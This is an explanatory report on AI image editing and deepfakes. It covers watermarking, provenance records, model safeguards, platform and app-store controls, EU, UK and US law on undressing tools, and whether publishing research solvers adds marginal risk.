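A watermark is a faint pattern that a program can read. It usually carries a message, such as a string of 100 bits that identifies the tool or the owner. Developers can add one to a finished picture using two neural networks trained together. One learns to hide the message in the pixels, and the other learns to recover it after the picture has been compressed, blurred or cropped. With training, both get better at using patterns that people don't notice and ordinary processing doesn't destroy.

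An AI company can also add the watermark during generation. Tree-Ring puts a pattern in a diffusion model's starting noise, and a checker later converts the picture back to noise and looks for the pattern. Stable Signature trains the decoder of a latent diffusion model so that every picture it produces contains the watermark.

Google DeepMind introduced SynthID, an invisible watermark, in 2023, and Google said in 2025 that it had marked more than ten billion pieces of content. Finding SynthID in a picture is good evidence that a participating tool produced or edited it. A negative result doesn't show that the picture came from a camera, because the picture may come from a tool that doesn't use SynthID, or the watermark may have degraded.

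Even a correct positive result doesn't show what changed, which was also the problem with the "made with AI" label on the Vancouver police photograph. Someone could also run an embarrassing but genuine photograph through an AI tool and point to the watermark as proof that the photograph is fake.

### What survives compression, cropping and editing

Tang and Bharati also tested four watermarks that a program adds to a finished picture. They hid a known message in the picture, processed the picture and measured the percentage of bits that the decoder read correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

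| Watermark | Strong JPEG compression | Cropping and resizing | One AI edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-Wide | 100 | 54 | 97 |
| VINE | 100 | 50 | 90 |
| TrustMark | 100 | 100 | 87 |
| WAM | 99 | 100 | 82 |

Compression had little effect on the four watermarks. Cropping reduced the two that best survived AI editing to about the level of guessing, while the two that survived cropping lost more of their bits to AI editing. No watermark did best on every test, so a tool's makers have to decide which kind of damage matters most. The AI editing figures are averages over four kinds of edit by InstructPix2Pix. Style changes did the most damage to three of the watermarks and reduced WAM to 73%.

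These percentages are the average share of bits read correctly, not detection rates. If TrustMark's decoder averages 87%, it might read about 87 of the 100 bits correctly in every picture, and a checker would recognise nearly all of them. It might instead read every bit correctly in 74% of pictures and do no better than guessing on the rest, in which case a checker would recognise only about three quarters.

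The length of the message determines how many errors a checker can tolerate. An unmarked photograph should match about half the bits by chance. If a checker requires 70 matches out of 100, an unmarked photograph passes about once in 25,000 times, assuming its bits behave like coin tosses. The detector in the earlier insurance example falsely flagged 495 of 9,900 genuine photographs, while a watermark checker with this threshold would falsely flag fewer than one of 9,900 unmarked photographs on average. Real decoders may favour certain bits, so their makers need to check this rate on a large set of unmarked photographs.

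WAM's message in this test had only 32 bits, and a similar false-alarm rate would require 27 or 28 of them to match. After one AI edit, an average of 26 matched. A checker that relied on the message alone could therefore miss many edited pictures, or it could lower the threshold and accept more false alarms. At a threshold of 23 matches, about 1% of unmarked photographs would be wrongly identified as marked.

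### Showing which part changed

A watermark can also reveal local editing if the camera or the photographer adds it before anyone alters the picture. WAM, short for Watermark Anything, estimates for each pixel whether the watermark is present. Suppose a phone watermarks a whole photograph of a car, and someone later inpaints a false dent over 4% of the image. If the editing tool pastes the original pixels back everywhere else, WAM should detect the watermark everywhere except on the dent.

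The missing patch in the watermark shows that something replaced those pixels, but not what was there before or why. The patch stands out only if the rest of the watermark survives. A latent diffusion editor that redraws the whole picture may weaken the watermark everywhere, and then the map no longer shows where the edit was made.

Robustness is a drawback in a watermark meant to reveal editing. Such a watermark should disappear wherever the content changes, while one that identifies the owner should survive as much editing as possible. Robust-Wide kept 97% of its bits after an AI edit, so finding its message intact is almost no evidence that the picture is unaltered. A newspaper that wants to know both who took a photograph and whether anyone has altered it may need two different watermarks.

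### Signed provenance records

A provenance record accompanies an image file and lists statements about the picture, such as which device took it, when, and whether someone edited it with AI. It doesn't hide anything in the pixels. The main standard, which the public often sees as Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies.

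A hash and a digital signature protect the record. A hash function turns the image data into a short string of characters, and changing even one pixel gives a completely different string. The camera or program puts this string in the record and signs the record with a secret key. To check a photograph, software recalculates the hash, compares it with the one in the record, and uses a public certificate to confirm who signed. When someone edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed record that refers to the old one. If the camera and every editing program support the standard, a viewer can follow the picture's history back to the camera.

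A valid record proves that the holder of a particular key signed the statements in it and that the file hasn't changed since, but not that the statements are true or the scene was real. For example, a camera will correctly sign a photograph of a computer screen showing a fake. The keys and cameras also have to be secure. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its signing service and then revoked its certificates after a photographer found that its Z6III camera could sign a picture it had not taken.

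A missing record proves nothing about whether a photograph was edited, since most old photographs never had one and new photographs can easily lose theirs. If the owner crops the picture in a program that supports C2PA, the record should list the crop. A program that doesn't support it may drop the record or leave one that no longer matches the pixels. A mismatch shows that the file changed after signing, but the change may have been harmless compression. A screenshot is a new file and doesn't inherit the record.

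One remedy is to add a watermark that links to a stored copy of the signed record. If a website removes the record from the image, a checker can read the watermark and retrieve the copy. The watermark contains a link because it is too short to hold the detailed history itself. A thorough enough edit can still destroy the link.

### Who uses provenance records?

Leica released the first camera with built-in C2PA signing, the M11-P, in October 2023. The standard reached ordinary phones in 2025, when Google's Pixel 10 began signing photographs taken with its camera app and Samsung's Galaxy S25 began attaching records to pictures edited with its AI features. Adobe's Photoshop and Firefly can also write these records. In 2024, OpenAI began adding them to generated images, and LinkedIn and TikTok began using them to label content.

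Product launches are a poor measure of adoption, because a provenance record has to stay with the image through every step between the camera and the viewer. When OpenAI introduced its records, it warned that most social media sites removed them from uploaded pictures, so someone looking at a reposted picture on a phone will often have no record to check. A newspaper that receives original files directly from its photographers can benefit now, since it controls most of those steps.

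### Downloadable models

A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can mark every picture before the user receives it. With a downloadable model, any marking happens on the user's computer. When the watermark is a separate step after generation, the user's software can skip it. The software can also omit a signed record.

Building the watermark into the model, as Stable Signature does, makes it harder to avoid. But the user can change the model's weights, and in Kang and colleagues' experiment, further training quickly undid a feature that a company had trained into an autoencoder. Some researchers are working on watermarks that survive such training. Even a perfect one would apply only to new models, because people have already saved copies of the old ones.

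A legal duty to mark AI content, such as the EU's, is much easier to enforce on a company's online service than on a private copy of a model. This matters because downloadable models seem to have produced most of the fully generated pictures on the message board that Cui and colleagues studied. Marks would be most reliable on pictures from large commercial services, whose users mostly have no reason to remove the marks, and least reliable on pictures from people who chose a private model to avoid controls.

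## What do developers, hosting sites and laws restrict?

Since watermarks and provenance records don't prevent editing, prevention has to come from the developer who trains the model, the company that runs it, or the website or app store that offers it. If they all fail, a platform can still take down the resulting image.

### Training data and model weights

Before training, a developer can use a classifier to remove sexual images from the dataset. A model trained on very little nudity will generate it badly.

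Filtering the training data always misses some sexual images. If a developer collects a billion images, of which 1% are sexual, and the classifier catches 99% of those, the training set still contains 100,000 sexual images. A stricter classifier would catch more, but it would also discard more medical pictures, paintings and beach photographs, and the model might then draw ordinary bodies less accurately. Filtering also can't prevent the false dent or the rewritten street sign, because a model learns to draw those from ordinary photographs of cars and signs.

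After training, a developer can try to remove a concept from the model's weights, which researchers call concept erasure. One common method retrains the network with the guidance formula reversed, so that its prediction moves away from the concept when the unwanted word appears:

new prediction with the word = old prediction without text − η · (old prediction with the word − old prediction without text)

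The number η sets how strongly the retraining suppresses the concept. Suppose that at one pixel the original network predicts noise of 0.2 without text and 0.5 with the word for the concept. If η = 1, the retrained network learns to predict 0.2 − 1 × (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1, so asking for the concept steers the picture away from it. The model may still draw the concept in response to other words or an uploaded photograph, and the retraining can damage related concepts that the developer wanted to keep.

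Filtered data and concept erasure both affect the weights, so they still work after someone downloads the model. But anyone with the weights can train them further, and Kang and colleagues' experiment showed how quickly that can undo a built-in protection.

### Requests and outputs

An online service can check the written request, the uploaded photograph and the finished picture. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that added a ban on undressing tools to the EU's AI Act, mentions safeguards including training a model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abuse.

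A request filter runs before the model generates an image, but intent has to be inferred from a few words. A request to change someone's clothes, for example, is normal in a shopping app. An output filter checks the generated image, however the user worded the request. It can score the image for nudity, for example, and the service withholds any image that scores above a threshold. The score can't show whether the person consented or even exists. But an editing service has the original photograph, so it could check whether the nude person has the same face as the person in the original, as Bouchaud and Faddoul did in their test for Hugging Face.

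Fraud is harder to filter because a picture of a dented car looks the same whether the dent is real or fake. The service knows that its own model added the dent, but not whether the user intends fraud, since a film studio might want the same edit.

The usage policies of OpenAI and Google prohibit non-consensual intimate imagery, and xAI's prohibits pornographic depictions of real people. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) write that most large general-purpose systems, such as ChatGPT, already have safeguards against such content, though nobody can guarantee that users won't get round them. The output of xAI's Grok in January shows that a company's written policy doesn't reliably predict what its tool will produce. Many of the pictures showed people in bikinis or underwear, which a rule against pornography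 may not cover.

An online service can also limit repeated attempts. If each forbidden request has an independent 2% chance of success, closing the account after three attempts limits the chance of at least one success to about 6%, compared with 64% over 50 attempts. The user can open another account, but that takes some effort.

### Why server controls don't travel with the weights

When a model runs on a company's server, the user sends a request and gets back a picture. The company's software handles everything in between, so the user can't skip a filter. If the company finds a weakness, it can fix it for every user at once.

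A downloadable model runs on the user's own computer. The developer may supply a filter, as Stable Diffusion's developers did, but it is a separate program, so the user can turn it off and still generate the same images. A watermark added after generation has the same weakness. The developer also can't see the user's requests, close an account or recall copies of the model.

### Hosting sites

Hugging Face's Spaces fall between an online service and a download, because outside developers write the tools but visitors use them through the company's website. Its content policy prohibits sexual content made "without explicit consent" and any sexual content involving minors. But in July 2026, the AI Forensics audit found that most of the top-ranked image editors it tested would undress a person.

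Two days after the audit appeared, Senator Margaret Hassan, the senior minority-party member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive. She repeated two replies the company had reportedly given *Wired*. In one, it acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards some developers of editing tools had adopted and said it was working on the problem. In the other, it said that filtering requests or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible.

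Hassan asked whether the company had ever tried to do this and what had prevented it. She also asked how Hugging Face reviewed a Space before publication, how many tools it had found that could make such images, how many it had removed, and how a victim could report one. She set a deadline of 20 August.

The technical objection is partly right, because a Space can contain almost any program and a single filter couldn't reliably inspect every request in all of them. But the host could instead run an automatic test like Bouchaud and Faddoul's on each image-editing Space and suspend the ones that fail.

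Taking down a Space doesn't affect copies of the model that people have already downloaded, and users can upload the model elsewhere, as they did when Civitai removed likeness models. But the takedown does remove a free tool that needs no installation or technical skill, which matters for people who wouldn't bother to run a model at home.

### App stores

Google's store policy prohibits apps that claim to undress people or see through clothing, even as a prank. Apple's guidelines prohibit overtly sexual or pornographic material in general. Both stores can easily reject an app that advertises undressing, but checking store descriptions would not have caught the face-swap apps that Daffalla and colleagues tested.

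An app store could find these apps by uploading test pictures, as the researchers did. It would have to repeat the tests, because many apps send photographs to a server, where the developer can change the model after the store approves the app.

On 2 December 2026, EU officials asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent undressing apps from spreading. The questions cover what the companies do to stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal ones. App stores are often the main way people reach undressing apps, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

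### The EU ban

The EU's ban took effect on the same day. It covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A separate ban covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, except for activities that national law permits, such as some criminal investigations and authorised safety testing.

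A provider, meaning a company or person that puts an AI system on the market, breaks the law if the system's purpose is to make the prohibited material. A provider also breaks the law if the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and such material is a foreseeable, reproducible result that doesn't require "significant technical modification". A face-swap app that readily produces nudes could therefore be illegal even if its developer advertises it only for jokes.

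In the preamble to the regulation, the European Parliament and Council say that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material from being produced or sufficiently reduce the likelihood of it. Providers must also respond to misuse that they observe or that someone reports. An app designed to make intimate pictures needs a reliable way to obtain and prove the consent of the person shown.

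The ban on use applies only to someone who uses a system to make the prohibited material, so a designer can lawfully retouch a landscape with an editor that lacks safeguards. The AI Act also exempts individuals whose use is purely personal and non-professional. When a pupil digitally undresses a classmate in a photograph, national criminal law may therefore be the only law that applies to the pupil.

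The definition of intimate material is narrower than many of the definitions behind the figures for Grok. It includes exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, but not realistic pictures of partly nude people whose intimate parts are covered. The ban on intimate material would therefore not have applied to many of Grok's bikini pictures of adults, though the people in them may have other remedies under national law.

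The regulation also distinguishes some kinds of restoration from abuse. Brightening an existing intimate photograph or changing its background doesn't count as manipulation, because it doesn't expose more of the body. Replacing a blurred area with an invented body presumably would count, even if the software's developer called it restoration.

#### Who enforces it, and what are the penalties?

The AI Act applies to providers that offer systems in the EU, wherever the providers are based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. The systems the AI Office handles include most of those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Individuals can complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

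The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the lower of the two applies (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A small undressing app with a turnover of €1 million could therefore be fined at most €70,000, which might not deter a profitable operator. Being forced to leave the EU market could cost it more.

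### The duty to mark AI images

The AI Act also requires providers to mark AI-generated or altered content in a form that software can detect. The marks must be effective and robust as far as technically feasible. For systems on the market before 2 August 2026, the deadline was 2 December, the day the ban took effect. Jarovsky gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of turnover, again with the lower figure for small companies.

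The duty doesn't apply to software that only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the picture or its meaning. This exemption may be hard to apply to restoration tools. Sharpening, which sounds like standard editing, changed the brand name on the bass guitar in the Auckland police photograph. A developer can't always know which photographs its tool will alter in this way, so marking everything is safer, although harmless corrections and serious changes then get the same mark.

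### Law in the United Kingdom

British law covers both people who make the images and people who supply the tools. In February 2026, creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to create one, became a criminal offence. According to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), Parliament had passed the law the previous year, but it came into force only after the controversy over Grok.

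Since 29 June, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has also made it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer a tool for generating such images. The offence covers a tool if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think it was for that use. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and company directors or managers who consented to the offence are also liable. An accused person has a defence if they prove they took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use.

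A host doesn't commit this offence by storing a user's tool if it didn't know what the tool was and removes it promptly after finding out. An audit that identified particular tools to their host could therefore have legal consequences as well as embarrass the company. In October, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave the police guidance on the offence.

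A separate offence covers tools for making sexual abuse images of children. It carries up to five years in prison. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* explains that the offence covers possession as well as supply. This is one of the few measures that can apply to a specialised model on a private computer.

MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reports that the Act also requires companies to remove intimate images within 48 hours of notification and prevent people from uploading them again. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) adds that the government can create a secure "do not share" list, which platforms could use to recognise known images. On 9 September, the regulator Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal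 intimate images and deepfakes.

### Law in the United States

The main federal law, the Take It Down Act, restricts publication but doesn't ban the tools. Knowingly publishing a real or synthetic intimate image without consent has been a federal crime since 19 May 2025, according to IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act*. Almost every state also has criminal laws on deepfakes.

The duties for platforms began a year later. The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, says platforms must let people report these images and must remove them, along with known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. Each violation can cost a platform $53,088. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) describes the covered platforms as websites, apps and services that provide a forum for user content. The FTC also sent warning letters to 12 "nudify" websites (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission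 warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply*, 2026).

A removal duty can limit how far an image spreads on a large social network, but the 48-hour deadline starts only when someone requests removal. Many of the ordinary people shown on the message board that Cui and colleagues studied may never learn that a picture exists, so they can't report it. A cropped or otherwise altered version may also need a new request because it isn't identical to the reported image.

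### Do the rules threaten general-purpose and open models?

Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann supported the EU ban but worried about its effect on open-source AI. In April 2026, while lawmakers were still negotiating the text, they argued that a developer who takes reasonable precautions shouldn't be liable when someone else removes them, and that responsibility belongs to the person who removed them and built the abusive tool.

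The final text partly addresses this concern. It still allows developers to build models that can generate images of people, and it doesn't prohibit a general-purpose model merely because someone could adapt it for abuse. A provider's duty to correct misuse also depends on how it released the system, including whether it was open source. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from an international network of hotlines for reporting child abuse material, also stresses that the rules are not a blanket ban on image generators.

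The hard cases depend on what "significant technical modification" means. Training a model on thousands of new pictures sounds significant, but it is less clear whether adding a small file that someone else trained would count. According to the preamble, safeguards must also account for foreseeable workarounds that don't need such a modification. A filter that any user can switch off may therefore not be adequate, which would push developers of open models towards filtering their training data or erasing concepts from the weights. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

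The European Parliament and Council argue that the restriction is a justified limit on freedom of expression because it covers only realistic, non-consensual depictions of identifiable people and excludes cartoonish ones. This seems reasonable, since an artist or medical educator can still generate nudity that doesn't show an identifiable person. The greater burden is likely to fall on small developers, who have to test their systems and show that their safeguards work.

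### Can authorities reach anonymous operators?

*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing EU rules miss most of the harm because it happens on small websites, often run anonymously or hosted outside the EU. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires only the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks such as gender-based violence. Smaller sites mainly have to respond to reports of illegal content.

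In late September 2026, a study searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. The sites were known for sexual deepfakes, leaked celebrity pictures or inappropriate candid photographs. The search linked 50 members to such material, 46 of them women. Eight women appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Pages about another 22 members placed a link to an undressing tool beside their biography or portrait. Many of the remaining results were search records for content that was no longer available or might never have existed. The study's headline figure of one in six women members therefore covers any link to these sites, not just deepfakes that are still online.

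Google still returned results for ten members from a site that authorities had seized in June. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to remove all results for a seized site automatically. They also want legal duties for app stores, payment companies, web hosts and the registrars that sell website addresses. Operators can hide from the police more easily than they can do without all these businesses. Undressing apps that earn millions of euros a year, for example, need a way to collect payments.

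Pressure on these businesses could affect far more people than prosecuting individual operators would, because many users find undressing tools through an ordinary search or app store. The Commission took this approach when it questioned Apple, Google and Meta. Such pressure would do little about free tools, and nothing about a model already on someone's computer. The EU ban is only a few days old, so there is no evidence yet of how much it will reduce abuse.

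### Edits that are not sexual

A ban on intimate images doesn't apply to the false dent, the rewritten street sign or the invented face of the ICE agent in Minneapolis, but other EU rules cover some of these edits. Since 2 August 2026, organisations and professionals who use AI to make deepfakes have had to tell viewers, a duty described in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the extra time for marking the output of older systems didn't delay this duty.

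The European Commission's *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines* covers steps that very large platforms and search engines should take against AI manipulation during elections. Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about genAI enabled nonconsensual deepfakes* reports that 61 privacy authorities issued a joint statement that also warned about non-sexual fakes, including defamatory depictions of real people.

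Disclosure rules help only with people willing to follow them, and someone who fakes a dent for an insurance claim won't label the photograph. Banning image editors would be much harder to justify than banning undressing apps, because the same editor can add a dent for a film or put a politician in an absurd scene for satire. The offence is using the picture to deceive somebody, which fraud and defamation laws already cover in many cases. An insurer relying on fraud law still has to prove that the dent is false.

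## Is the risk greater than with other image tools?

People falsified photographs long before diffusion models existed, and some of today's fakes would exist without these models. The marginal risk of a tool is the harm it adds beyond the harm people could already do with other tools.

Suppose 1,000 people would each like a false picture of someone they know. With manual editing software, ten of them have the skill and patience to make one. When an app can do the job in ten seconds, 200 of them make one. The app has added 190 pictures, even if none looks better than a hand-made one. Later, a second app of the same quality takes half of the first app's users and attracts five new people. People now use it to make 105 of the pictures, but it has added only five to the total.

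Most misuse studies count the pictures or downloads connected with a tool, so their figures can be far higher than the tool's marginal effect. But small effects add up. If 40 developers each release an app that leads five more people to make one picture each, the apps add 200 pictures, though every developer could truthfully say that their own app hardly mattered.

### Six kinds of tool

The table compares typical examples of six kinds of tool. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is an older type of image generator, trained to produce pictures that a second network will classify as real, while the second network is trained to detect them. Likeness models are text-to-image models trained further on one person's photographs, and research solvers are programs such as DPS and RePaint that researchers publish with their papers. The last column includes editors that don't use diffusion, such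 as LaMa.

| | Manual editing | GANs and face swaps | Text-to-image | Likeness models | Research solvers | Inpainting and instruction-based editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | High for a convincing fake | High at first, now low in apps | Low | Low to use, moderate to make | Programming | Very low |
| Time and cost | Often hours; software cheap or free | Seconds in an app | Seconds; often free | A training run, then seconds | Seconds to minutes on a graphics processor | Seconds; often free |
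| Source photos | One | One or two | None | About 20, or none if someone shares the model | One | One |
| What survives of the real photo | Everything outside the edit | Face from one photo, scene from another; or a close copy | Nothing | Only the likeness | Whatever the measurements contain | Everything outside the mask, or a close copy |
| Control | Every pixel | Identity, or traits such as age | The general scene | One person in any scene | Weak, unless it accepts text | A chosen area, a written request or both |
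| Detectability | Traces of splicing | Varies; GAN faces fool many people | Easiest for whole-image detectors | Similar to text-to-image | No autoencoder trace if it works on pixels | Hard when the edit is small |
| Where a safeguard can attach | Provenance records, publication | Apps, app stores | Training data, servers, hosts | Hosting sites | Very few places before publication | Servers, hosts, app stores; little on a private computer |

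The skill needed to make a deepfake has fallen quickly. As Daffalla and colleagues describe, the first online communities for fake sexual videos used free programs such as DeepFaceLab. Users had to collect pictures of the target, prepare sets of faces and train a model themselves. With a face-swap app, they now need two photographs and a few taps. Of the face-swap apps that Daffalla and colleagues audited, 68.3% had other features that could make deepfakes, such as turning a picture into a video or synthesising a voice.

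GAN editing also became much faster. Before someone can edit a real photograph with a GAN, software has to find a code, here a list of 512 numbers, from which the GAN would generate that photograph. Dinh, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *HyperInverter*, trained one network to estimate this code in a single pass. Other networks then adjust the GAN's weights to restore details the code misses, such as a hat. A user can then change the person's age, pose or smile by changing the code. Reconstructing a face took 0.09 seconds, compared with 104 and 270 seconds for two methods that run a separate search for each photograph.

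However, the recovered face is only an approximate copy. Its PSNR was 21.4 dB, a typical error of about 0.08 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and the background changed along with the face. Manual editing leaves the surrounding pixels alone, and an inpainting tool can do the same by pasting the original pixels back. Such a tool is also as easy to use as a text-to-image generator, a combination that no older kind of tool in the table offers.

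This combination matters most when the fake has to show a particular thing. For example, an insurer expects to see the claimant's own car, with the right number plate, in front of the right house. A text-to-image generator can draw a dented car, but not the claimant's. A likeness model can reproduce a particular person's face, but it still generates the rest of the scene from scratch. An inpainting tool can add the damage to a real photograph of the claimant's car.

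Research solvers are much less convenient than ordinary image editors. The user has to install the code, write down the forward operator and find a diffusion model trained on suitable images. Some solvers also need their own training. *DiracDiffusion* (Fabian, Tinaz and Soltanolkotabi, 2023) uses a network trained to reverse one kind of damage, such as a gradually increasing blur. It runs quickly, typically in 20 to 100 steps, but each new kind of damage needs a newly trained network. Someone faking an insurance claim would have little reason to go to this trouble when an ordinary editor accepts a one-sentence request.

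Safeguards are easiest to add on a company's own servers. Grok's undressing function, for example, eventually went behind a paywall. Manual editing software can't easily distinguish a deceptive brush stroke from a harmless one.

None of these differences depends much on whether the tool uses diffusion, and how a developer packages a model affects the risk more than its underlying mathematics does. LaMa's large edits were about as hard to detect as those of diffusion models, and Grok's pictures may have come from an autoregressive model.

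### How often do AI pictures fool people?

Microsoft's online quiz, Real or Not, provides one of the few comparisons between kinds of tool. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025) analysed about 287,000 judgements that some 12,500 people made from 1 to 8 August 2024. Each game showed 15 pictures, one at a time, drawn from 350 real photographs and around 700 AI-generated images. Players were right 62% of the time.

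About two thirds of the pictures players saw were AI-generated, so someone who answered "AI" every time would have scored above average. But players weren't simply guessing, since they labeled 63% of the AI-generated pictures as AI and only about 40% of the real ones.

Players were right less than half the time on two kinds of picture: faces made with a GAN, a technique that was already ten years old, and photographs in which Stable Diffusion XL had replaced part of the scene. Roca and colleagues suggest that players often misjudged the GAN faces because they look like amateur snapshots, whereas newer generators tend to produce polished, studio-like pictures that people have learned to recognise. They attribute that style to the training images, not to the type of model.

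The inpainted pictures were a hard test in one respect, because the only strange things a viewer could notice were flaws in the drawing. Software picked an object in a photograph, a second model described it, and Stable Diffusion XL replaced it with a new object that fitted the same description. A dog might become a different dog, for example. The pictures show how well an edit can blend in, but not whether people would believe a false claim based on it.

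Roca and colleagues also warn that the quiz can't be used to rank the generators. The mix of easy and difficult pictures differed between generators, so GAN faces may have scored well partly because the researchers chose good examples. Still, two of the most deceptive AI pictures fit the idea that using a real image helps make a fake convincing. They were the only diffusion-generated pictures that fewer than a quarter of players identified correctly, and Amazon's Titan model made both from a guiding image as well as a text description.

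The three pictures that players misjudged most often were all genuine. Only 12.6% of players correctly identified as real a photograph of American troops in Afghanistan in which a fast shutter had frozen a helicopter's rotor blades. Widespread AI editing can therefore also do harm by leading people to dismiss real evidence as fake.

The generators in the quiz, which also included DALL-E 3 and Midjourney 6, are now more than two years old. Roca and colleagues expected images from newer ones to be harder to spot, and the results in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) are consistent with that. In Pavão's test, 165 people judged portraits, half of them made with Midjourney 7, and were right 54% of the time. They labeled 52% of the AI portraits and 44% of the real ones as AI, a much smaller gap than in Microsoft's quiz.

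The newer generator only partly explains the results, because Pavão also ran each description several times and kept the most realistic pictures. He defends this selection by arguing that people who share such pictures do the same. His participants, recruited largely through his own networks, took about seven seconds per picture on average, and those who looked for longer did better. Someone scrolling through a social network would probably look for less time and might not ask whether a picture was real.

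His pictures were also wholly generated, so they provide little evidence about local edits. In Nebioglu and colleagues' 2026 test of inpainted photographs, people flagged 64% of the edited pictures and 28% of the real ones, a better result than in either quiz. The tests used different pictures, so their results don't establish a clear trend.

None of the three studies compared AI edits with careful manual ones, which would be much more informative about marginal risk. If people miss half of all AI edits but would also miss half of a skilled retoucher's, AI has made deceptive pictures easier to produce, but each one is no more likely to fool people.

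### What do researchers say about their own tools?

Warnings about deepfakes predate today's image editors. In 2021, Dinh and colleagues wrote that an attacker could use their GAN method to turn a real face photo into a deepfake, and that its speed might make real-time fake video possible. They hoped their work would also encourage better detection.

Papers on diffusion have made similar points. Fabian and colleagues warn that people could use diffusion models to fabricate misinformation, and that a reconstruction can contain realistic but false features. They urge great caution where safety depends on the image. Vu and colleagues present their method for speeding up inpainting as a tool for restoring photographs and removing objects. They acknowledge that people could use it to deceive and call for work on detection, but at least three of the four papers they cite for this are about a different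 safeguard, erasing concepts from image generators.

These statements describe the harm but don't include an estimate of how much the new method adds to it. The papers' results allow a rough one. Dinh and colleagues' concern about real-time video depends on HyperInverter's speed, but at 0.09 seconds per face it was slightly slower than two earlier methods in their comparison, which took 0.07 and 0.08 seconds. It could process about 11 frames a second, less than half the rate of ordinary video. Its main improvement was in quality, as a face-recognition network's score for how well the copy matched the original person rose from 0.56 with the better of those two methods to 0.60.

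The results for InverFill, the method by Vu and colleagues, are similar. Combined with SDXL-Turbo, a fast image generator, it filled a hole in a picture in 0.70 seconds, while slower tools in the same test took between 1.2 and 23 seconds. At those speeds, the same processor would produce about 5,100 pictures an hour instead of as few as 150. But SDXL-Turbo took 0.66 seconds without InverFill. Adding InverFill improved the pictures somewhat, raising a score that predicts human preferences from 27.26 to 27.42. An existing combination of SDXL-Turbo and the inpainting tool BrushNet scored 27.37, also in 0.70 seconds. InverFill therefore offered very little extra to a person who wanted quick, realistic edits.

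DiracDiffusion is harder to judge because it improved both accuracy and realism. When filling holes in faces, the version tuned for accuracy had a PSNR of 26.98 dB, against 25.62 for DDRM. Greater accuracy means a picture closer to the truth, which doesn't help someone who wants a false one. The version tuned for appearance produced more realistic results, with an FID of 39.43 against 54.37 (lower is better), and realism could help a forger. But the forger would have to train a new network for each kind of damage, which makes that benefit difficult to use.

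Denker and colleagues come closest to an argument about marginal risk. They mention deepfakes, disinformation and false reconstructions, but say their benchmark evaluates existing methods and adds no new ability to generate images. They also say it focuses on identifiable problems, where the risk of misuse is "less dominant".

The mathematics supports this second point, since a user can choose between MILL LANE and HILL LANE only if the measurements allow both.

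However, this protection comes from the problem, not the solver. A user can turn one kind of problem into the other by drawing a mask over the letter. Denker and colleagues conclude that filling in a lot of missing content realistically requires a generative prior, and a forger needs one too.

### Does publishing a better solver add risk?

Studies of documented abuse mostly describe ready-made tools that are easier to use than research solvers, such as phone apps, chatbots, web pages and downloadable models that thousands of people share. The studies weren't designed to detect research solvers, and a finished picture doesn't usually reveal which solver made it, so they can't rule out that someone has used one for abuse.

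A new solver probably adds little to the risk. Most research on solvers aims to make reconstructions agree better with the measurements, whereas a forger wants to depart from them. The realism comes largely from a diffusion model that is already public. Anyone who can install a solver and write a forward operator can also run an open image editor that takes instructions in plain English. Publication also benefits safety, because Denker and colleagues needed openly described methods to show that several solvers add false details to CT scans.

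Code that only specialists use today can later be turned into an app, as happened with face swapping. Individual techniques also spread. The blended sampling in text-guided inpainting tools uses the same idea as RePaint, and FlowDPS, which builds on DPS, guides Stable Diffusion 3.0 and accepts a written description. Once a method is published, nobody can withdraw it, and app developers can copy it without including the researchers' warnings.

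Each of these papers changed very little alone, so a policy of reviewing them one at a time would probably allow them all. Together, two decades of such papers could turn a task for specialists into one that anybody can do. Holding back one paper would do little to prevent this, since other groups are working on the same problems and might soon publish something similar.

How a tool is released seems to affect the risk more than its mathematics does. A free web page that accepts any photograph and any request, with no filter, makes it easier to add a false dent to a photograph, while a proof that a solver converges to the posterior does not. Researchers could publish the method, code and test results and still put a filter on a public demonstration. They could also make their impact statements more useful by saying whether the new tool needs less skill, less time or fewer photographs than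 the easiest existing one.

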